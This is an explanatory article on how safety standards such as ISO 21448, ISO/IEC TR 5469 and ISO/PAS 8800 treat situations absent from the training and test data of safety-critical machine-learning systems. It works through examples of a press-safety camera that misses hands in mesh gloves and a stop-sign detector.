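# How quality standards for safety-critical machine learning deal with situations absent from training and testing

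## Why testing a learned system can miss situations it will meet in use

Safety-critical machine learning is the use of learned models in machines whose errors can injure people, such as cars that brake by themselves, aircraft and industrial robots. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the examples well enough. Several bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), now write documents on how to show that such a system is safe enough to use. Much of that work deals with the fact that a machine in use will sometimes meet an unknown situation, meaning one that neither its training data nor its tests represented.

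### Training, test and operational data

The developers of a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians collect images of roads and pay people to mark the pedestrians in them. Most of these images become training data. The developers hold back the rest as test data, which play no part in the training, and score the model by the share of test images it gets right. Once the car is on the road, the camera produces operational data, which are images of whatever is in front of it. Nobody marks those images, so a wrong answer can go unnoticed until the driver brakes hard or the car hits something.

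A test score matters only as an estimate of how the model will perform on operational data. The *MLEAP Final Report*, from a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) project, describes the data behind a model as samples of the operational context, and a sample can be unrepresentative. Test images for a driving system often come from the same drives as the training images. Situations that were not recorded on those drives are then missing from both sets, so the score does not measure how the model handles them.

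Conventional software is easier to test than a learned system because engineers write down what it must do. For example, an engineer specifies that the brake must engage when an obstacle is closer than a certain distance at a certain speed, a programmer implements this in a few lines of code, and a tester tries values just above and just below the threshold. One test can stand for thousands of inputs because the tester can read the code and confirm that it treats them all alike. Testers can also find untested requirements by listing each requirement in a table beside its tests.

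No engineer can write a specification of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has about 10^24,000 possible values. Developers supply labelled examples instead of a specification, so *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts functions inferred from data with functions hard-coded from requirements. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models are so nonlinear that a slight variation of the input can change the output significantly. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model that is right about one image will be right about a nearly identical one.

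Learning is only partly to blame for this. Developers can still write requirements for the whole car, and a hand-written controller will also meet situations on public roads that its programmers never thought of. Nolte and colleagues argue that the field distinguishes too sharply between "AI" and "classic" systems, because uncertainty about an open world remains whatever technology a system uses. That seems right, but learning adds a second problem because the examples serve as part of the specification, and nobody can tell from the examples alone which situations are missing.

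### What a perfect score is worth

Suppose that some situation makes up one in every 100,000 inputs in use, and that the developers test on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from that same use. Each draw misses the situation with probability 0.99999, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

About nine times in ten, the test set does not contain the situation at all.

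Suppose that, before the test, an engineer thinks the model is equally likely to always fail in this situation or always handle it correctly, and that the model gets every other input right. A perfect score is certain if the model handles the situation and still 90.5% likely if it always fails. After a perfect score, the engineer should therefore lower the probability of failure only from 50% to 47.5% (0.905/1.905), so the score is almost no evidence of how the model handles this situation. A fleet of cars that processes a million such inputs a day will meet the situation about ten times a day.

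Enlarging a random test set is a slow way to find rare situations. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 inputs, developers need about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including it even once, and they could not estimate how often the model fails there from one example. There can also be many kinds of rare situation. If 1,000 kinds each occur once in 100,000 inputs, together they make up 1% of use, but a random test set of 10,000 inputs will on average miss about 905 of them.

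These figures also make real tests look more informative than they are, because they are calculated as if each test case were drawn independently from actual use. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from a few drives contain far fewer than 10,000 situations. The drives may also not resemble actual use.

### Five ways a situation can be unknown

The standards usually start from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for driving functions that depend on sensing, includes place, time and environment in the ODD, as well as the vehicle's speed, computing power and sensing ability. Only a car with full automation has an unlimited ODD.

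A situation can lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) and still be missing from the data. Combinations of conditions are easily missed. The data may contain rain, country roads and cyclists, but no cyclist on a country road in the rain. University of York's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios* gives the common remedy, which is to define the ODD, derive scenarios that cover it, and check them against data collected from vehicles in operation. This check is useful, but developers cannot run every scenario. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by an association for automotive standards, calls exhaustive execution impossible and presents large-scale simulation as a promising alternative.

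Other situations lie outside the ODD, so the developers had no reason to collect data on them, but the system can still meet them in use. Snow may start in the middle of a journey, for example. ISO gives an example of direct misuse in which a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Such situations naturally call for a fallback rather than more training data. The system has to detect that it has left the ODD and then, for example, hand over to the driver or stop.

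An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data by some stated measure or domain boundary, and a system can meet one without leaving its ODD. For example, an overturned lorry on a sunny motorway can be inside the ODD and unlike every training image. An ordinary-looking street can also be outside the ODD because it is in a country the ODD doesn't cover. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples from outside the training distribution as an example of unsafe unknowns, and samples from outside the ODD as an example of unsafe knowns. This classification is useful as a first approximation, but the two groups can overlap.

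Sometimes the data contain a situation but in the wrong proportion. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between how often kinds of input occur in use and how often they occurred in the data. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. If 2% of the test images were taken at night, the overall error rate is about 0.2%. For owners who do 30% of their driving at night, it will be about 1.6%, eight times as high.

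It is hard to test situations in the proportions in which they occur in use. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) reviewed ISO 21448 in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* and found that most stages of the work call for traffic statistics. One requirement concerns dependence between conditions. For example, if low sun blinds the camera and occurs at the hour when children walk to school, multiplying the two separate frequencies underestimates the risk. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, conclude that only recordings from customers' cars can supply such figures, on the assumption that scattered roadside observation is not representative enough.

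Data that were right on the day of release can also go out of date because the world changes. Cities may repaint their lanes, a new kind of vehicle may become popular, or a government may alter the traffic rules. Engineers use the word "drift" for a distribution shift that develops over time. Tests before release could not have included these new situations, so the maker has to deal with them afterwards. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the maker must define a field monitoring process before release, and may have to redo the risk evaluation when assumptions about the environment or traffic regulations no longer hold.

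Testing can also miss a situation that nobody considered when writing the specification. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the sign is not in the specification. This is worse than an ordinary gap in the data because the sign is also missing from the developers' list of conditions, so they can cover 100% of the list and still have no image of the sign. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that ISO 21448 allows for repeated rounds of experiment but presumes that developers can reach a complete enough specification before deployment. The clause on field monitoring partly answers this criticism, since it implies that some surprises are expected after release, but the decision to release still depends on a judgement about surprises that have not happened yet.

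These five ways overlap. When a model with ten-year-old data encounters an electric scooter, the world has changed, the data has a gap, and the specification quite possibly has one too. The five are still worth distinguishing because a measure that addresses one may not address another. For example, collecting more images from the same streets will not help with next year's traffic rules.

### ISO 21448's four areas

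Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a camera model with no faults can still overlook a pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers such functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can lead to harm. An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition exposes it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The weak perception is the insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

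ISO sorts the scenarios in which a system will operate by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. A scenario here is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events over a stretch of time.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Area 3, which contains unknown hazardous scenarios, matters most here. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that the approach is original because it treats this area explicitly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current standard, describes how scenarios should move between areas. If a test driver discovers that a steel plate in the road triggers the brake, for example, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. The engineers then improve the function or restrict where drivers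 may use it, which moves the scenario to Area 1. Area 4 is not considered further.

The 2019 text aimed to shrink Area 3 as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", which limits the work but not the danger. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the 2022 edition instead aims to reduce the probability that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour to an acceptable criterion, and the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. For example, a thousand scenarios that each occur once in a billion kilometres produce a total of one event per million kilometres, while a single scenario that occurs every 10,000 kilometres produces a hundred events over the same distance.

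"Known" in this scheme means known to the developers, whether or not it appears in the data. Engineers can know about kangaroos but have no images of them in the data, and a training set sometimes contains things that nobody on the team has noticed.

A harder problem is that nobody can count the situations in Area 3. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023; SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality") notes that the standard provides no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set, and suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the risk that remains after safety measures. Random testing alone will shrink the area slowly, because 10,000 random inputs have only about a one-in-ten chance of including a situation that occurs once in 100,000. Developers therefore also search for hazardous situations deliberately, by varying the parameters of scenarios,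 and make statistical arguments about those they have not found. The standard gives the example of working out how far an automatic braking system must be driven in testing.

### Which documents bind anyone

A company has to follow an ISO document only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it to, and some kinds of ISO document are meant to require more than others. ISO describes International Standards as its core product, giving rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an International Standard.

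A Technical Specification covers a subject that is still developing or on which the members cannot yet agree on a standard. It is published for immediate use and to gather feedback. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) is a Technical Specification. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and lasts at most six years, after which ISO converts or withdraws it. ISO 21448 began as a Publicly Available Specification in 2019. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is still one, and in October 2026 ISO registered the first parts of a full standard series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

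ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, describes risk factors and methods for cases where training data replace the specification. As a Technical Report, it is only informative and sets no requirements that a company could comply with. Drafts have even less authority. The cover of ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) carried a warning that the text could change and that readers were not to call it an International Standard before publication. The same caution applies to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, Part 3, on which voting closed on 28 April 2026.

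In ISO's 2019 text, only the short statements of objectives were binding on anyone claiming compliance, and the rest was guidance. A developer could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that the work had achieved them, so "complies with" can mean that a company has made a supported argument rather than passed a fixed test.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding on companies within its scope. Standards also have some indirect legal weight. Nolte and colleagues explain that product laws typically require development in line with the state of the art, which can include research, standards and industry practice.

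Aviation standards for machine learning are less settled. The European agency, EASA, has worked mainly through guidance, but Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint document on machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft, and a presentation from the same month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

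Two other documents concern safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case that researchers wrote for a demonstration system, and one of the few available to the public.

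| Document | Kind and date | Status in December 2026 | Case or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical Report, January 2024 | Published | Training data in place of a specification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly Available Specification, December 2024 | Published; standard series begun | Stop-sign detector |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Technical Specification, November 2025 | Published | Test coverage of a learned model |
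| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft International Standard, December 2025 | Draft; voting closed in April | Statistical tests of robustness |
| EU AI Act | Law, 2024 | In force, applying in stages | Legal duties on robustness |
| ISO 21448 | International Standard, June 2022 | Published; second edition at working-draft stage | Automatic emergency brake |
| EASA guidance and research | Agency guidance and project report, 2024 | Published; specific requirements in preparation | Data coverage and generalisation in aviation |
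| *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* | Research safety case, 2022 | Published; no regulatory force | Pedestrian braking system |
| UL 4600 | Standard, first edition 2020 | Published | Two failures on public roads |

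## ISO/IEC TR 5469: functional safety when training data replace the specification

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective electronics and software working correctly. Under IEC 61508, the main general standard, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they systematically list the ways the machine could cause harm and judge each risk. For each hazardous event, they then specify a safety function to bring the machine into a safe state or keep it there.

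Suppose an operator loads metal sheets by hand into a stamping press. The hazardous event is the press closing on the operator's hand, and the safety function is to stop the press when a hand enters the opening. A camera could watch the opening, and a learned model, such as a neural network, could decide whether each image contains a hand. ISO/IEC wrote TR 5469 partly for developers who want to use a learned model in this way. Its closest worked example is a warehouse robot whose cameras trigger a protective stop.

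IEC 61508 deals with two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures occur at a rate engineers can estimate. Systematic failures have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and continue until somebody removes that cause. If the network cannot recognise a hand in a black glove, that failure is systematic. For software, IEC 61508 tries to prevent such failures with long lists of techniques, such as tracing every safety requirement to the design and running every statement and branch in tests.

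An annex to TR 5469 assesses how each technique in these lists applies to AI. Many techniques work for the software libraries that run a neural network but are very difficult to apply to the network itself. For example, engineers can specify that a car must detect all pedestrians, but they would struggle to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. Branch coverage has a different weakness, because neural networks typically contain no branching statements. A tester could probably run all of the network's code, and so reach 100% coverage, with one photograph of an empty press and no images of a hand.

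### Why verification is difficult

ISO/IEC TR 5469 introduces verification with the statement that "What is not in the data cannot be learned", and adds that a model will probably learn what is in the data, though not always perfectly. The first statement makes more sense as a rule that developers should not rely on behaviour that no data represented. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a network that has seen bare hands and brown gloves will often recognise a grey glove too, and TR 5469 itself includes generalisation among the properties to examine.

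TR 5469 then describes five problems, the first of which is the missing specification. The training data take its place, together with the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. If the network overlooks a hand holding a rag, nobody can look up the requirement that the programmers got wrong, because it is expressed only by whether rags appear in the thousands of training images.

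Developers also cannot test a learned model's mitigations one at a time. In a conventional system, engineers usually design mitigations not to interfere with each other, so they can verify each one separately. In a neural network, all the training examples adjust the same parameters. If developers add 2,000 images of oily hands, the network may not get better at recognizing oily hands, and it may get worse at recognizing hands in shadow, so they would have to repeat the tests for every hazard after each retraining.

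Limited test coverage has a similar cause. Testers of ordinary software base some tests on the problem description and others on the code's structure, and the two sets of tests roughly match. For example, a rule about speed has its own branch in the program. A neural network usually has no identifiable part that deals with gloves, so tests based on its structure reveal little about which gloves it can handle.

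The fourth problem is unpredictability. Testers cannot work out in advance what a trained network will do with a new image, so its answers can look random even though it normally gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same image.

Drift causes further problems after release. ISO/IEC uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs, such as when a factory replaces its camera or the light changes with the season. It also applies the term to training data that were unrepresentative from the start. In "concept drift", the right answer changes even though the inputs may look the same. Suppose a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the press needs 0.2 seconds to stop. The camera must then react when the hand is 40 centimetres away. If the factory speeds up the press so that it needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the distance grows to 60 centimetres. A hand at 50 centimetres, which the developers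 had labelled as safe, now requires a stop. Retraining can correct this, but updating safety software takes a lot of work, so ISO/IEC advises planning for updates from the earliest stages of design.

Despite these problems, ISO/IEC expects developers to design models that give safe outputs "even in the presence of previously unknown inputs". It also acknowledges that developers typically cannot verify how a model behaves on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. These two positions are compatible only if safety does not depend on the model recognising the input. Developers can come close to this on a press because stopping it is safe. They can train the network to recognise an opening with no hand in it, and have the press stop for everything else. An odd-looking glove would then stop the press unless it looked like part of the normal scene. This causes more false alarms, and operators who lose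 production to them may be tempted to switch the camera off. Stopping is not always safe for a car on a motorway, where a sudden stop can cause a crash.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI components on two scales. One of them, the technology class, describes how far known methods can establish that a component is safe. Developers can build and review a Class I component, such as a simple linear formula whose coefficients an engineer chose, under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk as far as necessary. For Class III, nobody knows of such methods. One product can contain components of several classes. The code libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

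The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The right-hand column gives examples for the press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | Network stops the press |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | Network reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI tool writes code for the stopping function |
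| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | AI tool writes code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Network warns the operator, so hands enter less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Network counts finished parts on a separate computer |

At Level D, developers can apply the concepts of existing standards to components of any class. At the other levels, a Class II component needs an additional set of requirements, and ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III components when it published TR 5469 in January 2024. Levels A1 to C also assume that all learning takes place during development, so the scheme does not cover a press camera that keeps learning on the factory floor.

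The press camera is at Level A1, but its class is a matter of judgement, and developers could easily be too generous. ISO/IEC puts the warehouse robot's network in Class II because developers can identify methods for each property they want it to have. These methods include test plans, pixel-level and image-level performance indicators, and a rule fixed in advance for when to stop testing. The definition of Class II also requires the methods to reduce the risk enough, but the example does not show that they do, because it sets no numerical target for any of them. A developer who followed the example could probably put almost any vision network in Class II.

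### The four data criteria

If the training data stand in for a specification, developers can at least compare the data with the hazard analysis. ISO/IEC proposes four criteria for this:

1. Every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis has corresponding data.
2. For each identified risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
3. For each of these situations, the test data are large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system.
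4. For each of these situations, the results stay stable under variations that a person would regard as the same case.

Suppose the hazard analysis for the press lists three scenarios: the operator reaches in to straighten a crooked sheet, the operator reaches in to clear a jam, and a second worker reaches in from the side. The developers film all three, which satisfies the first criterion.

The developers then list the conditions that could vary: four hand coverings (none, and the three gloves that the factory issues), three levels of light, three angles of entry, three degrees to which a sheet hides the hand, and left or right hands. This makes 216 combinations for each scenario, or 648 in all. For medium-level requirements, ISO/IEC suggests covering at least every pair of values, an idea from combinatorial testing, with stricter coverage where the risk demands it. The developers also look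 for accidental patterns. For example, if they filmed all the gloved hands in the morning, they can film more in the afternoon or remove some recordings to restore the balance.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 ties the amount of test data to how reliably the function must reduce the risk. IEC 61508 grades safety functions on four levels, and a frequently used function at the second level must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a hand enters the closing press once every 100 hours, the network must miss fewer than one entry in 10,000. The developers need about 30,000 independent recordings without a single miss to show this with 95% confidence. This calculation leaves no allowance for a failure of the camera or the brake.

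The third criterion requires "complete coverage", which nobody can achieve for images. TR 5469 acknowledges elsewhere that developers cannot prepare enough labelled tests for all outcomes. An annex, taken mainly from a guideline by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, lets developers loosen the coverage standard for a case with too little training data, as long as they check that case individually in tests of the integrated system. This is pragmatic, but the cases with too little data will often be the rare ones.

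For the fourth criterion, the developers can shift, darken and blur the images slightly and check that the network still finds the hand. This is a form of metamorphic testing, and it needs no new labels because the right answer stays the same. ISO/IEC also recommends keeping the test data independent of the training data, for instance by giving the tests to a separate team. It recommends smaller models where they meet the other objectives, because large ones can be too sensitive.

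### A glove that nobody listed

Suppose the press meets all four criteria. The developers have data for every scenario and all 648 combinations, the network has found the hand in all 30,000 recordings, and its results are stable. A few months later, some workers cut themselves on the edges of the steel sheets and start wearing fine steel mesh gloves. On camera, the gloves look much like the sheets, which the network has learned from thousands of images not to classify as hands, so it misses every hand in a mesh glove.

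If workers wear mesh gloves in 1% of entries, the network misses at least 1% of hands, 100 times the rate that the tests seemed to rule out. The press will fail to stop for a hand about once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million. A company with 100 such presses, each running 4,000 hours a year, should expect 40 such failures a year. The statistics were correct for the kinds of entry that the developers recorded, but the mesh glove was an unknown situation. The stability tests did not reveal the problem either, because darkening a picture of a leather glove does not make it look like a steel mesh glove.

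With hindsight, a mesh glove is plausibly a reasonable variation, which would mean the data never met the second criterion. But developers have to apply the criterion before the accident, and those who decide which variations are reasonable will often have written the list themselves. All four criteria start from the hazard analysis, so developers cannot use them to find what it leaves out.

ISO/IEC suggests that developers improve the list by drawing on existing hazard lists, cases from earlier systems, exceptional cases from early trials and brainstorming with users. These methods take little effort and are worth using, but they mostly collect what somebody already knows. An operator might well have mentioned mesh gloves, for example, if the factory had ever used them.

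### Simulation and physical tests

ISO/IEC recommends simulation for exploring large numbers of scenarios, including those too dangerous or expensive to stage. For example, a simulator can generate a million images of hands under a press and record exactly where each hand is, without putting anyone at risk. Engineers can also introduce faults, such as a camera image that freezes just as a hand enters. The results depend on the quality of the simulator, so developers should first assess whether it suits the purpose, can reveal faults, works correctly and reproduces real measurements.

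Physical tests cover far fewer cases than simulations, but they include effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays. Developers use these tests to check the simulator's accuracy and to find hazards missing from the hazard analysis.

This second use matters for the mesh glove because a simulator draws its gloves from a library that somebody compiled, so a million simulated hands may not include one in steel mesh. Filming ordinary work is more likely to capture one. If workers wear mesh gloves in 1% of entries, 300 entries give a 95% chance of recording at least one. Somebody would still have to compare the network's outputs with the video, because the network would not detect the gloved hand. Filming also works only for fairly common surprises. ISO/IEC also recommends using reported incidents to extend the test scenarios, but on a press the first reported incident may be an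 injury.

### Supervision and switching

Tests will not find every unexpected situation, so the rest of the machine should limit the damage a wrong answer from the model can do. ISO/IEC TR 5469 favors an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the model alone, and describes several ways to build one.

The developers can add a run-time monitor that switches to a fallback. On the press, the monitor might compare each image with the training data and cut the power if the image differs too much. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data when the inputs are as complex as images, and that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor must also react early enough for the fallback to work. If the press needs 0.2 seconds to stop, cutting the power 0.1 seconds before it reaches the hand is too late.

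Another option is supervision, in which a conventional function keeps the model's outputs within safe limits. For example, the network could choose the speed of the press, while a light curtain (a row of light beams across the opening) stops the press whenever something interrupts a beam. Steel mesh interrupts a beam just as leather does, so the developers don't have to anticipate the glove. Because the press would no longer rely on the network to stop it, the developers might be able to treat the network as Level C. ISO/IEC mentions such a redesign as an option when developers cannot construct reliable tests, but warns that limits can be so tight that the learned component brings no benefit. A light curtain also stops the press for a harmless rag, and the factory may have bought the camera to avoid such stops.

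The developers can also use several models and stop the press if any of them detects a hand. Two networks that each miss 1% of hands will both miss only 0.01% if their errors are independent, but still 1% if they miss the same hands, such as those in mesh gloves. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore suggests diversity, for example in teams, training data, labelling rules or sensors. Two teams working from the same hazard analysis could easily both leave out the mesh glove. Different sensors seem the most promising for the press, since a depth sensor might detect the shape of a hand whatever covers it.

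### The planned requirements

TR 5469 does not require developers to do any of this. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in June 2024, and although it is labelled an Indian Standard on the cover, it still only describes methods. Germany, Denmark and Australia have also adopted it, according to the catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC document.

The planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to include requirements. According to the original proposal, the general functional safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 it deleted that project and registered a series, with Part 1 for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples.

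A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is developing the series, according to ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 1 would not replace IEC 61508, since engineers are to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to the scope on *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. The latest listed stage is for Part 3, for which voting and comments on ISO/IEC's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

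## ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a stop-sign detector

ISO/PAS 8800 is the car industry's guidance on AI in safety-related functions. It covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning. It extends ISO 26262 (for faults) and ISO 21448 (for functional insufficiencies) to the AI parts of a car, so engineers use it alongside both.

ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements on the product or the process. Developers instead write a project-specific assurance argument, which is in effect a safety case for the vehicle's AI parts. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope because engineers do it for the whole vehicle under the older standards.

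The developers therefore have to supply most of the numbers themselves. Hawkins (2025) works through an example of how to do this in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins is a computer scientist at the University of York and a co-author of AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned models. The example is a simplified demonstration that goes through the development process once. ISO has since begun a technical report on such cases, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

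### From missed signs to a percentage of frames

The example system uses a camera to recognise road signs. Software first cleans up each video frame, and can reject one that is too dark or too noisy. A neural network then draws a box around each sign and names its type. The car combines these results over time in a database of nearby objects, and a decision component uses it to choose when to brake.

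The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle begin with the number of missed stop signs they can accept per 1,000 miles. They also consider how many stop signs the car will meet, how many frames it will record of each, and how quickly it can brake on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The component detects a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
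- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none in more than 99% of frames.
- It places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h, a car takes 5.8 seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera running at 25 frames per second records 144 frames in that time. The 95% requirement allows the detector to miss the sign in about seven of them. Seven scattered misses would do no harm, but misses may cluster because consecutive frames look alike. A detector could overlook one stop sign in 20 completely, find all the others in every frame, and still meet the requirement. The limit on false detections has a similar weakness. At 1% of frames, it allows one imaginary stop sign every four seconds, so the decision component has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

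Hawkins gives neither the acceptable number of misses nor the calculation that leads to 95%. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) find this step missing from ISO/PAS 8800 itself. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from targets for the AI component that somebody has already derived from the acceptable risk for the vehicle, although the older standards are vague about how to derive them for systems of this kind. The objection seems right for the stop-sign example, where the meaning of 95% depends on how the misses cluster.

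This step is easy to get wrong, because a percentage that sounds strict can be very loose for a component that runs all the time. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) derive requirements for software that decides whether a car is on a road suitable for hands-off driving. They ask for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software makes at least five estimates per second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the first requirement would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the second allows only one. They offer the list only as a proof of concept.

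### What a mean average precision of 0.90 measures

Hawkins combines the three requirements into one target for the network, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. To calculate mAP, testers first decide which of the network's boxes are correct. For each one, they divide the area it shares with a hand-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. A box counts as correct if this ratio is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

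The network also gives each box a confidence score. Testers start with the most confident boxes and add less confident ones in steps. At each step, they calculate precision (the share of included boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real signs that those boxes have found). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes of sign, or sometimes over several overlap thresholds.

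A single score makes it easier to compare models, but it can hide that a model fails the original requirements. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 stop signs with no false alarms and misses the other ten. Its precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.9, and zero after that, so its average precision is 0.90. This detector meets the target while missing 10% of the signs, twice what the 95% requirement allows.

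The score is also a poor guide to position. Suppose a car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, and a sign 75 metres away should appear 10 pixels wide. If the network draws the box 11 pixels wide and high, the overlap can still be as high as 0.83, but the estimated distance is about 7 metres too short.

Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements, using distances calculated from the video, but the example does not include this justification. Developers could avoid much of the problem by also setting separate targets for recall, false detections and position.

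### Six features and 1,728 combinations

The network must reach 0.90 in bad conditions as well as good ones. Hawkins lists six features of the surroundings and notes that the list is simplified.

| Feature | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
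| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

From the performance and robustness targets, Hawkins derives five requirements for the data:

1. The images are representative of what the vehicle's own camera will record.
2. All the signs are ones found on British roads.
3. Each hand-drawn box encloses the whole sign, including any hidden part.
4. There are equally many samples of every sign in the British regulations of 2016.
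5. There are samples of each viable combination of the six features.

The last of these is very demanding. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes of sign. Covering every combination for every class would take at least 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 images, which is more than the dataset contains.

Limiting the tests to "viable" combinations removes some, since low sun rarely causes glare in thick fog. But one image per combination would still reveal very little about how reliably the network finds stop signs. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of them in one combination, developers need 59 independent images without a miss, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. For all 1,728 combinations, they would need 101,952 images of stop signs alone.

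The real shortage is probably worse. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer*. That benchmark has 51,840 images, 30 of each physical sign, so it covers only 1,728 signs, an average of 40 per class. (It is a coincidence that the number of signs equals the number of combinations.) The camera passed each sign once, mostly in one set of conditions, so 40 signs can represent only about 2% of the combinations. All the images come from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded in March, October and November 2010.

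Those images are also cropped closely around a single sign, but a detector has to find signs in a whole street scene. The companion set, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has whole scenes but only 900 images.

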